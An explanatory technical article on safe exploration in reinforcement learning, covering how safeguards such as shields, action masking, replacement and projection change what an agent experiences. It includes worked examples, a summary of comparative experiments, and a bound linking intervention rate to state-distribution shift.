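# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how intervention during training changes what an agent experiences and learns

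## Background: learning by trial when some trials are forbidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior, without being told which action was correct. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way without unacceptable harm during training. A common approach is to place a safeguard between the agent and the world. This safeguard may be a software filter, a backup controller or a person, and it can block or change an action before the action takes effect. It prevents accidents, but it also changes what the agent learns because it alters the experience the agent learns from.

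### States, actions and values

A delivery robot on the upper floor of an office building follows a route past an open stairwell. The standard description of its task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, the squares of floor where the robot can stand), a set of actions (ahead, back, left, right), a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

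The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability with which it picks each action in each state. Its aim is a high return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.86 to the return. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. $Q^*$ is the action value under the best possible policy.

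The robot receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step, 10 for delivery at the door, and −100 for falling down the stairs. Delivery and falling both end the episode. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping ahead from the last square before the door has a value of 10. The square before that lies beside the stairwell. Stepping ahead from there has a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, while turning right sends the robot down the stairs and has a value of −100.

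The robot starts with none of these figures and can get them only by trying actions, which is called exploration. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the robot continues to turn into the stairwell on about one visit in forty, no matter how low its estimate for that turn falls. Over a hundred visits, the chance of at least one fall is about 92 per cent.

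### Four learning rules

Each step produces a transition $(s, a, r, s')$, made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Learning rules differ in how they use transitions.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action and nudges it after each transition:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the term in brackets is the new estimate minus the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the estimate for "ahead" beside the stairwell is still 0, the estimates for the square by the door are already correct, and $\eta = 0.5$. After the agent steps ahead once, the estimate becomes $0.5 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 10) = 4$.

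Sarsa differs in one term. It replaces the maximum with the value of the action $a'$ that the policy actually picks next, so the rule stays the same except that the bracket becomes

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

If the robot's next pick is a random "back", worth 6.2, the same step moves the estimate only to 2.29. Unlike Q-learning's, Sarsa's values therefore reflect the reward the agent loses through its own random moves.

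Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, usually), and a classic method of this kind, REINFORCE, runs a whole episode and then, for each step $t$, applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\gamma^t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

This makes an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. The justification is the policy gradient theorem, which gives the slope of expected return $J$ as

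$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,]$$

The subscripts mean that the states must come from $\rho_\pi$, the visited-state distribution (how often the policy reaches each state, with later steps discounted), and the actions must come from the policy itself.

Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate $V(s)$ of the expected return from state $s$. At each step, the method computes $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which measures how much better the step went than the critic predicted. It then uses $\delta_t$ in place of $G_t$ to update the actor, and also to correct the critic, without waiting for the episode to end.

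### Whose data is it?

Sarsa, REINFORCE and the basic actor-critic method are on-policy: their updates are right only for data from the current policy. Q-learning is off-policy. It can use transitions from any source, as Murphy points out, including older versions of the policy and logs from a system that never learned at all. This is why agents that store their past in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly need an off-policy rule. (Some actor-critic methods are off-policy too. They train a critic on replayed data much as Q-learning does, and train the actor to find the action that the critic rates highest.)

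A standard classroom gridworld, which has no safeguard, shows the difference. The agent must walk from one corner to another along a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 per step and −100 per fall, and it moves at random with probability ε = 0.1. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and sometimes falls because of its random moves. Sarsa takes those random moves into account, learns a longer path away from the edge, and collects more reward during training.

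If a safeguard blocks every step off the edge, Sarsa no longer benefits from keeping away from it, since random moves there no longer lead to a penalty. The values it learns are correct for the agent and safeguard together, rather than for the agent alone. For policy-gradient methods, both subscripts in the theorem fail, because the action that takes effect may not be drawn from $\pi_\theta$ and the states now depend on the safeguard as well as the policy.

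Off-policy learning only partly solves this problem. Tabular Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the learning rate decreases appropriately and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working safeguard deliberately violates the second condition. If the table starts at zero and the training data include only actions that took effect, the robot's estimate for turning into the stairwell stays at zero forever. Early in training, when every ordinary step has so far brought only a reward of −1, that estimate makes turning into the stairwell the robot's highest-valued action.

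The usual statistical correction for data collected under a different policy is to weight each sample by the probability that the learner's policy would take that action, divided by the probability under the policy that produced the data. This cannot help with actions that never occur in the data. Off-policy data can also make learning unstable. Murphy describes the "deadly triad" as the combination of off-policy data, an approximate value function (such as a neural network), and estimates built on the algorithm's other estimates. The classic demonstration has seven states and no rewards, so every state's true value is zero, which the approximator can represent exactly. The parameters still grow without bound when the data come from a policy that mostly takes a different action from the learner's policy. Practical systems use stabilisers, such as a frozen copy of the network for computing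 targets, so safeguarded Q-learning will not necessarily diverge, but its stability is not guaranteed.

### Harm during training counts

Most reinforcement learning theory evaluates only the finished policy, while research on safe exploration also considers what happens during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Such harm hardly matters for a game-playing program, but a robot that needs forty falls to learn to avoid stairs could be wrecked before it learns. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, say that most real-world applications need safety during training, and mention drones in unknown surroundings and machines that work near people.

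Concern about risk in reinforcement learning predates deep learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) traces the discussion back at least to Heger's 1994 work. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how to avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that exploration causes, and tested an algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Their 2015 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defines the field so that safety constraints may apply during learning, deployment, or both. It also provides the field's usual classification, which sorts the methods into two families.

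One family of methods changes what the agent maximises. The survey repeats an example of Heger's with two policies whose expected returns are nearly equal, 311 and 310 (plus the same small term in each case), but whose worst outcomes are 44 and 310. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy, and one that maximises the worst case picks the second. Maximising the worst case can make an agent too cautious. The survey reports that Gaskett tested a worst-case version of Q-learning in a cliff world with random transitions and found it extremely pessimistic. The other family, to which safeguards mainly belong, keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using a measure of risk or outside knowledge such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. García and Fernández observe that most ordinary exploration methods do not account for the risk of actions.

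A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included safe exploration in a short list of research problems in AI safety, while acknowledging that it was arguably the most studied of them. The paper points out that ε-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid dangerous actions, and that an agent following a coherent exploration plan over many steps may do even more harm than one acting at random if the plan is bad. As an example of a safeguard, it describes a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over and climbs whenever the ground is too close. The paper argues that this approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but that a power grid can fail in too many ways for designers to anticipate them all.

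Several of the directions the paper proposes are effectively safeguards. The designer can let the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, permit only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, or have a person check the risky ones. The paper acknowledges that the agent may take too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or take them too quickly. People also stop checking. *Revisited* discusses accidents with self-driving cars and, based on its reading of the official investigations, attributes them primarily to people neglecting the safety features they were responsible for, rather than to how those features functioned technically.

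### Penalising the error, or stopping it

The simplest way to teach a robot about stairs is with a penalty, such as the 100 in the example. A more careful method separates cost from reward and limits the cost. The agent maximises expected return subject to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$, where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. If a fall has a cost of 1 and future costs are not discounted, $d = 0.01$ permits one fall per hundred episodes on average.

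Both versions let the agent make mistakes and learn from them. Krasowski and colleagues call them soft constraints, under which the agent can explore every action and state, is often unsafe at the start, and usually ends up with a safer policy, though without a formal guarantee. The designer needs no model of the robot or the building, which is an advantage when mistakes do little harm, and the agent gets first-hand data about what it should avoid.

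A safeguard stops the error instead. Write $a_t$ for the proposed action, the one the policy chose, and $\tilde a_t$ for the executed action, the one that took effect. In the form that Krasowski and colleagues give for replacing unsafe actions, a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ equals 1 if a check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\tilde a_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } \varphi(s_t, a_t) = 1 \\ \psi(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

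where $\psi(s_t)$ supplies some verified action (the choice of it is a design question of its own). The check has to look further than one step. A state counts as verified only if at least one verified action is available there, so a robot that starts in a verified state and takes only verified actions can always continue safely. All of this rests on a model that covers everything relevant the real system might do. To stay on the right side of that requirement the check errs towards refusal: it may block harmless actions, but it must never pass a dangerous one. Between the soft and the hard approach lie safeguards with probabilistic guarantees, which let an unsafe action through occasionally.

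With a safeguard in place, one step of training runs like this:

```
state s_t
  -> the policy proposes a_t
  -> the safeguard checks a_t in s_t
       if it passes:  executed action = a_t
       if it fails:   executed action = a different, permitted action
  -> the environment returns reward r_t and next state s_(t+1)
  -> the memory stores (s_t, which action?, r_t, s_(t+1))
  -> the learning rule updates the policy; repeat from s_(t+1)
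```

An intervention occurs when the agent's chosen action fails the check, and the intervention rate is the share of time steps with an intervention. If the rate is zero, the loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. Each intervention changes which action the agent tries. The robot never turns into the stairwell, for example, and if the safeguard always substitutes "ahead", the robot tries "ahead" more often than it would have alone.

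The robot also visits different states when a safeguard intervenes. The training data no longer include the bottom of the stairs, as intended, but they may also lack the positions just short of a fall, from which the robot would need to recover if it later ran without the safeguard. The robot visits the squares beyond the stairwell more often, because episodes that would have ended in a fall now continue to the door.

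Intervention also changes what the training data mean. Suppose the robot proposes the right turn, the safeguard sends it ahead instead, and it delivers its parcel for a return of 8. An ordinary learning rule uses one action per record, but here there are two, the one proposed and the one taken. Whoever trains the robot has to decide whether the 8 is the return for turning right, for going ahead, or for proposing a right turn in a building where a safeguard always intervenes.

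## Choosing how to intervene: masking, replacing or projecting actions

Whoever trains the robot has to decide how the safeguard handles unsafe actions before deciding what to record. Krasowski and colleagues divide the options into masking, replacement and projection. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. Replacement lets the agent choose freely but swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action. Projection changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action. If the safety check is sound, all three keep the robot off the stairs equally well, but they differ in which safe actions the robot practises.

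### The three formulas

Let $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$ be the safe action set, meaning the actions that pass the check in state $s$. Masking sets the probability of every other action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

$$\pi_m(a|s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)} \pi(a'|s)}$$

Suppose that when the robot is beside the stairwell, its policy picks "ahead" with probability 0.4 and "back", "left" and "right" with probability 0.2 each. Masking removes "right" and divides the other probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.5 for "ahead" and 0.25 each for "back" and "left". "Ahead" is still twice as likely as "back".

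In Q-learning, which has no probabilities to rescale, masking restricts both the choice of action and the maximum in the learning rule to the safe set. The new estimate becomes $r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')} Q(s',a')$. If the maximum still included unsafe actions, the misleading zero that the table keeps for the untried turn into the stairwell would spread to the estimates for neighbouring squares.

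Under the replacement rule given earlier, most designs either draw the substitute $\psi(s)$ uniformly at random from the safe set or take it from a backup policy, such as a braking routine. In the example, a random draw adds 0.067 to the probability of each safe action, so "ahead" rises to 0.467 and the other two rise to 0.267. If the backup policy always steps back, the probability of "back" doubles to 0.4 and the probabilities of the other two safe actions don't change.

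Projection solves a small optimisation problem at each intervention:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

Projection needs a way to measure the distance between actions. This is simple for speeds and steering angles, but it is hard to say whether "left" or "back" is closer to "right", so researchers mostly use projection for continuous actions.

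### Where the unsafe probability goes

The differences are easier to see with a continuous action. Suppose the robot chooses a sideways speed between −3 and 3, with a wall on its left and the stairwell on its right, and only speeds between −1 and 1 are safe. Its policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. About 38 per cent of the speeds it proposes are unsafe, with 31 per cent too fast to the right and 7 per cent too fast to the left. The table shows how each method handles these unsafe speeds.

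| Method | Where the unsafe 38 per cent goes | Chance of an executed speed from 0.9 to 1 | Mean executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, by renormalising | Over the safe range, in proportion to the policy | 5.8% | 0.14 |
| Random replacement | Evenly over the safe range | 5.5% | 0.09 |
| Replacement by a backup action (stop) | All onto speed 0 | 3.6% | 0.09 |
| Projection | 31 per cent onto speed 1, 7 per cent onto −1 | 34.5% | 0.33 |
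| Masking, by rescaling | Every proposal shrinks to a third | 1.4% | 0.17 |

Projection stays closest to the policy's proposals, which had a mean of 0.5, but the robot spends a third of its time at the limit of what is safe. Random replacement turns every refused proposal into a random safe action, which adds exploration but makes it harder for the robot to exploit what it already knows. Using a backup action gives the robot a lot of experience of stopping.

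Projection also maps proposed speeds of 1.2, 2 and 2.9 to the same speed, so their outcomes look identical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, which complicates gradient-based learning.

The last row of the table needs some explanation. With continuous actions the sum in the masking formula becomes an integral over the safe set, which is awkward to compute when the set has an irregular shape in several dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler kind of masking, which they describe as the first for continuous actions. It stretches or shrinks the whole action range $[a_{\min}, a_{\max}]$ onto the safe range $[\tilde a_{\min}, \tilde a_{\max}]$:

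$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{\tilde a_{\max} - \tilde a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + \tilde a_{\min}$$

With several action dimensions, both ranges must be axis-aligned boxes with the same centre. Rescaling changes even harmless proposals, so a proposed speed of 0.9 becomes 0.3. The same policy output also produces different speeds in different places, depending on how much room there is.

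Replacement and projection can both make the executed action differ from the one the policy sampled, which can cause problems for on-policy algorithms. An agent that samples from the masked policy $\pi_m$ avoids this mismatch because it executes the action it sampled.

### Finding the safe action set

All of these formulas require a way to compute $\varphi$. For discrete problems, a common tool is model checking, which checks every behaviour a model allows against a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses it to construct a shield and gives the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. After each switch, the valve must keep its new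 setting for three seconds.

The construction treats safety as a game. The environment picks any flow the model permits, the controller picks a valve setting, and the controller loses if the system ever breaks the rule. For the tank, this game has 602 states. An algorithm finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of them. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the tank to 100, which the rule excludes. With an inflow of 1.5 and an outflow of 0.5, the tank would reach only 97 litres, but the shield still blocks the action because the worst case is possible.

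Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation the shield could no longer prevent. A coarser model is consistent with more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

A probabilistic version relaxes the demand for certainty. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software toolkit, TempestPy, that computes the risk of each action as

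$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, p_{\min}(s')$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. An action counts as safe if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$, and if no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky ones. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that keeps taking 1 per cent risks could still reach nearly 10 per cent after ten of them.

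Most of the tools for continuous systems come from control engineering. One is the invariant set, a region in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside the region, despite any disturbance within stated limits. Checking an action then requires looking only one step ahead, to see whether every state it could lead to lies in the region. The region itself is hard to compute. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a classic method, handles regions of almost any shape but becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables, according to Krasowski and colleagues. Methods that restrict the shape of the region scale better.

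A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The usual condition, $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as the state nears the edge. If $h$ is the robot's distance from the stairwell and $\alpha(h) = h$, a robot half a metre away may approach at no more than half a metre per second. In many mechanical systems, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then linear in the action, and projection becomes a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

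Finding a suitable $h$ is harder, especially among moving obstacles. Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems for filters of this kind. The conditions may permit no action, or the system may deadlock.

Predictive control plans several steps ahead instead. It accepts an action if it can find a sequence that starts with that action, stays safe throughout, and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If it can't find one, the system follows the rest of the sequence it found at the previous step.

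All of these methods depend on a cautious model, so each blocks some safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a car stands at the roadside forever. Some safeguards learn from data and become less strict during training. A wrong model is worse than a cautious one. Alshiekh and colleagues use a game in which any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer holds once the real environment does something the model rules out.

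### Before the agent's choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two points in the loop where a designer can use a set of safe actions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which amounts to masking. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice afterwards and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

The preemptive shield effectively gives the agent a different decision problem, one without the unsafe actions. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. Pranger and Könighofer, whose toolkit offers both shields as wrappers around a standard programming interface, give the same advice nine years later. They add that correcting an action after the agent has chosen it may bias the learning signal.

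Sometimes the agent also needs to know the state of the shield. For example, whether the tank's valve may close depends on how long it has been open, which the agent cannot tell from the water level. If the agent observes both the water level and the shield's state, and the substitute for a refused action comes from a distribution that is fixed during training, then the agent, shield and environment still form an ordinary Markov decision process. Algorithms that provably converge without a shield then also converge with one, but to the best behaviour under that shield.

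The two placements can behave almost identically. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the agent can submit a ranking of several actions, and a post-posed shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If a Q-learning agent ranks every action by its estimated value, the shield picks the safe action with the highest value, which is also the greedy choice under masking. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a similar substitute as one option, along with a fixed braking action and the action with the lowest risk.

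In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 by 9 grid while another agent circled the middle. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route. Part of that advantage may have come from extra learning, since the agent could update its estimates for up to four actions after one step. The paper's other tests, with a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest, mainly compare shielded agents with unshielded ones, and the shielded agents did at least as well.

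### Which method performed best

Krasowski and colleagues directly compared all three methods in 2022 and 2023, using two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent balances an inverted pendulum, a task with two state variables and one action. The second has six state variables and two actions, and the agent must keep a drone that moves only in a vertical plane hovering at a set point despite random disturbances. Every method used the same region of safe states.

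They trained five algorithms, with ten random seeds each. PPO is an on-policy method and ran in a continuous and a discrete version, DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and TD3 and SAC are off-policy actor-critic methods. In the main comparison the agents learned from the actions they had proposed. (Storing something else changes some of the results.)

No safeguarded agent broke the safety rule. On average across the five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward on the drone task than projection or masking and intervened much less than projection, but results varied a good deal between algorithms. The table gives the trained agents' mean reward on the drone task with the safeguard still in place, followed by the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards nearer zero are better.

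| | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Backup replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

(The masking row has no rates because Krasowski and colleagues measure something else there, a ratio between the sizes of safe action sets.)

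Masking did best with TD3 and was the worst safeguard with continuous PPO. Random replacement did well with discrete PPO and TD3 but did worse than projection with continuous PPO, where a backup controller worked better. With SAC, random replacement scored −0.15 and intervened on 5 per cent of steps, while projection scored −0.20 and intervened on 52 per cent. Several of these gaps are no larger than the standard deviations. Without a safeguard, discrete PPO earned slightly more than with any of the safeguards, and it did not break the rule in this final test.

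The best explanation for projection's weak result is that it concentrates actions on the boundary of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that an action on the boundary often leads to a state where the next safe set is small. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent has few safe actions left, and the safeguard must intervene repeatedly. Small numerical errors also caused problems, because an action exactly on the boundary can end up just outside it, or the solver may report that no solution exists. A random replacement is usually in the interior of the safe set and leaves more safe actions for the next step.

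Masking had a different disadvantage. The box that the rescaling formula requires may cover only part of the true safe set, so the agent loses safe actions that the other methods permit. Masking's result on the drone therefore partly reflects the limits of the box. None of these explanations has been tested separately, and Krasowski and colleagues say it is unclear how much the choice of replacement action matters on harder tasks.

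The evidence is also narrow. In both tasks, the agent has to hold a system steady near one point. On the pendulum, the methods performed nearly the same, and with TD3 all of them and the unsafeguarded agent scored −0.07. Krasowski and colleagues think the results are likely to transfer because engineers often reduce a real system to a small model plus a disturbance, but they also call for comparisons on more complex benchmarks.

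Other experiments they review gave mixed results. Ceusters and colleagues found that a backup controller beat random replacement in energy management. Brosowsky and colleagues found that training converged slightly faster with masking than with projection in adaptive cruise control. Wang found that a driving agent reached the goal less often with masking than with projection, though her masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

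Later work has not changed this picture much. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls replacement the best-performing method and often the easiest to implement, but it bases the performance claim on the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues and so does not confirm it independently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes projection as particularly common in continuous control, even though that benchmark favored replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (June 2026) compare masked agents with unshielded ones on small grids. The masked agents learned quickly and had few accidents, which supports masking in discrete settings but does not show that it beats replacement.

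The result on continuous masking most needs revision. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends continuous masking from boxes to more expressive sets of actions and demonstrates this on four benchmark tasks. This addresses the limitation that hurt masking on the drone, so the old ranking should carry little weight for anyone who can use the newer forms.

### Making the choice

Masking is the natural starting point when the number of discrete actions is modest. It is easy to implement, and the agent always executes the action it samples. It requires one safety check per action per step, but for small problems the designer can compute all the results before training. *Excluding the Irrelevant* reports earlier work in which masking trained agents more efficiently than penalizing irrelevant actions, and the advantage grew with the number of actions. If the learning algorithm cannot accept a mask,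 a post-posed shield with a ranking of actions has nearly the same effect.

With continuous actions, the choice of intervention depends more on what the designer already has. With a reliable backup controller, replacement needs little computation, because the safeguard can check the proposed action and, if it fails the check, execute one already known to be safe, without working out the whole set of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues consider using a backup controller this way the only feasible form of replacement when time is short and the situation is complex.

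Random replacement needs no backup controller, but it still has to find a safe action. The simplest way is to draw random actions until one passes the safety check. If a third of the action range is safe, as in the sideways-speed example, this takes three draws on average. If only 2 per cent is safe, it takes an average of fifty, which may be too many for a robot that has to act every few milliseconds.

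Based on their own experience, Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function or a predictive controller already exists. In those cases, the constraints are already written down, and the optimisation is often fast enough to run at every step. The solver will still sometimes fail, so the system needs a backup controller or the remainder of an earlier plan to follow. They propose that aiming slightly inside the safe set rather than at its edge may also help, but they did not test this.

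## Working out which states the agent will and will not see

Interventions change which states the agent visits, so whoever trains it needs to know which states will make up the data and which will be missing, ideally before training begins.

### Visit frequencies and coverage

The visited-state distribution has an exact form, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write as

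$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\big[\Pr(s_0 = s) + \gamma \Pr(s_1 = s) + \gamma^2 \Pr(s_2 = s) + \dots\big]$$

Here $\Pr(s_t = s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values of $d^\pi$ add up to 1. If the agent follows the policy and stops before each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $d^\pi(s)$ is the probability that it is in $s$ when it stops. The agent takes nine steps on average before stopping when $\gamma = 0.9$ and ninety-nine when $\gamma = 0.99$, so a discount factor near 1 gives more weight to states that the agent reaches late.

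Coverage is about whether the data include what the agent will need later. One common measure, from the theory of learning from fixed data, is the ratio

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\text{later}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

which compares how often the finished policy will be in a state and take a given action there with how often the data contain that pair. A value of 5 means that some pair is five times rarer in the data than in later use. If the data lack a pair altogether, the ratio is infinite, and more training under the same safeguard won't bring it down.

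### A corridor with a cliff

Take a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 5. Square 0 is a cliff and square 5 is the goal, and reaching either ends the episode. The agent starts on square 3 and, knowing nothing yet, steps left or right with equal probability. Let $n_i$ be the expected number of visits to square $i$ per episode. The agent leaves each square in either direction half the time, so

$$n_1 = \tfrac12 n_2, \quad n_2 = \tfrac12 n_1 + \tfrac12 n_3, \quad n_3 = 1 + \tfrac12 n_2 + \tfrac12 n_4, \quad n_4 = \tfrac12 n_3$$

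The 1 in the third equation represents the start of the episode. The first two equations give $n_2 = 2n_1$ and $n_3 = 3n_1$, and the last gives $n_4 = 1.5n_1$. Substituting these into the third gives $n_1 = 0.8$. Half the visits to square 1 end with a fall, so the agent falls in 40 per cent of episodes.

A safeguard that acts as late as possible replaces a step left from square 1 with a step right. Every visit to square 1 then leads to square 2, so the second equation becomes $n_2 = n_1 + \tfrac12 n_3$. Together with the first equation, this gives $n_2 = n_3$, and the third equation then gives $n_3 = 4$.

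If a more cautious safeguard turns the agent back at square 2, then $n_1 = 0$, $n_2 = \tfrac12 n_3$ and $n_3 = 1 + n_2 + \tfrac12 n_4$, which again gives $n_3 = 4$.

| | Visits to squares 1, 2, 3, 4 | Steps per episode | Share of time on square 1 | Steps per arrival at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 1.2 | 6 | 13% | 10 |
| Turned back at 1 | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 12 | 17% | 12 |
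| Turned back at 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 0% | 8 |

The late safeguard makes the agent spend more of its time beside the cliff. Because it prevents only the final step, a walk that would have ended in a fall continues and often comes back to square 1. The early safeguard removes square 1 from the data. Square 2 appears about as often as before (25 per cent of the time, down from 27), but the data from it contain only steps to the right.

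The late safeguard's data never includes "left from square 1". If the same random agent later ran without a safeguard, the ratio of that state-action pair's frequency in later use to its frequency in the data would be infinite. Counting only squares would miss this gap, because no square would be more than 1.2 times as common in later use as in the data. These figures describe the start of training. As the agent learns to head for the goal, it steps left less often, so visits to square 1 and interventions both become rarer.

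### What the intervention rate can reveal

Nobody can solve such equations for a robot arm. A trainer can usually measure the intervention rate, though, and a lemma by Achiam and colleagues turns it into a limit on the shift. They needed the lemma to compare a policy with its own next version after an update. But an agent and its safeguard together also behave as a policy, provided that the state includes anything the safeguard remembers, so the lemma applies here too. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

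$$\lVert d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi} \rVert_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi' \Vert \pi)[s]\big]$$

The left side is the L1 distance, the sum over all states of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no state in common. $D_{TV}$ is the total-variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. On square 1 of the corridor, the late safeguard moves a probability of 0.5 from the left action to the right action, so $D_{TV}$ is 0.5 there.

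The mean of $D_{TV}$ is at most the intervention rate, because only an intervention changes an action. Masking leaves no refused proposals to count, so the trainer instead uses the probability that the unmasked policy gave to blocked actions. The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped, so the trainer can use the intervention rate logged during safeguarded training, as long as later steps are discounted in the same way as in $d$.

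The proof starts from an exact expression for the difference,

$$d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi} = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}\,(P_{\pi'} - P_{\pi})\,d^{\pi}$$

where $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under $\pi$. The last two factors give the displacement caused by a single step, whose size is at most twice the mean of $D_{TV}$. The inverse matrix adds up what becomes of that displacement afterwards. At worst a displaced agent stays displaced forever, so the total is at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large.

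At an intervention rate of 1 per cent and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $18 \times 0.01 = 0.18$, so at most 9 per cent of the agent's discounted time moves to different states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same rate gives $198 \times 0.01 = 1.98$, out of a maximum of 2. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, and at that value the bound reaches 2 at an intervention rate of about half a per cent.

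With a bound of 1.98, the data may have shifted by anything from zero to 1.98, so a low intervention rate is no reassurance. Suppose a robot begins each episode by choosing between two wings of a building that have no connecting door. It always picks the east wing, the safeguard always sends it west, and no further interventions follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the first step has a weight of 0.01, so the discounted intervention rate is 1 per cent, yet every state after the first differs from those the robot would have seen without the safeguard. The true distance equals the bound, 1.98. If both choices led to the same square, the rate and the bound would not change, but the true distance would be zero.

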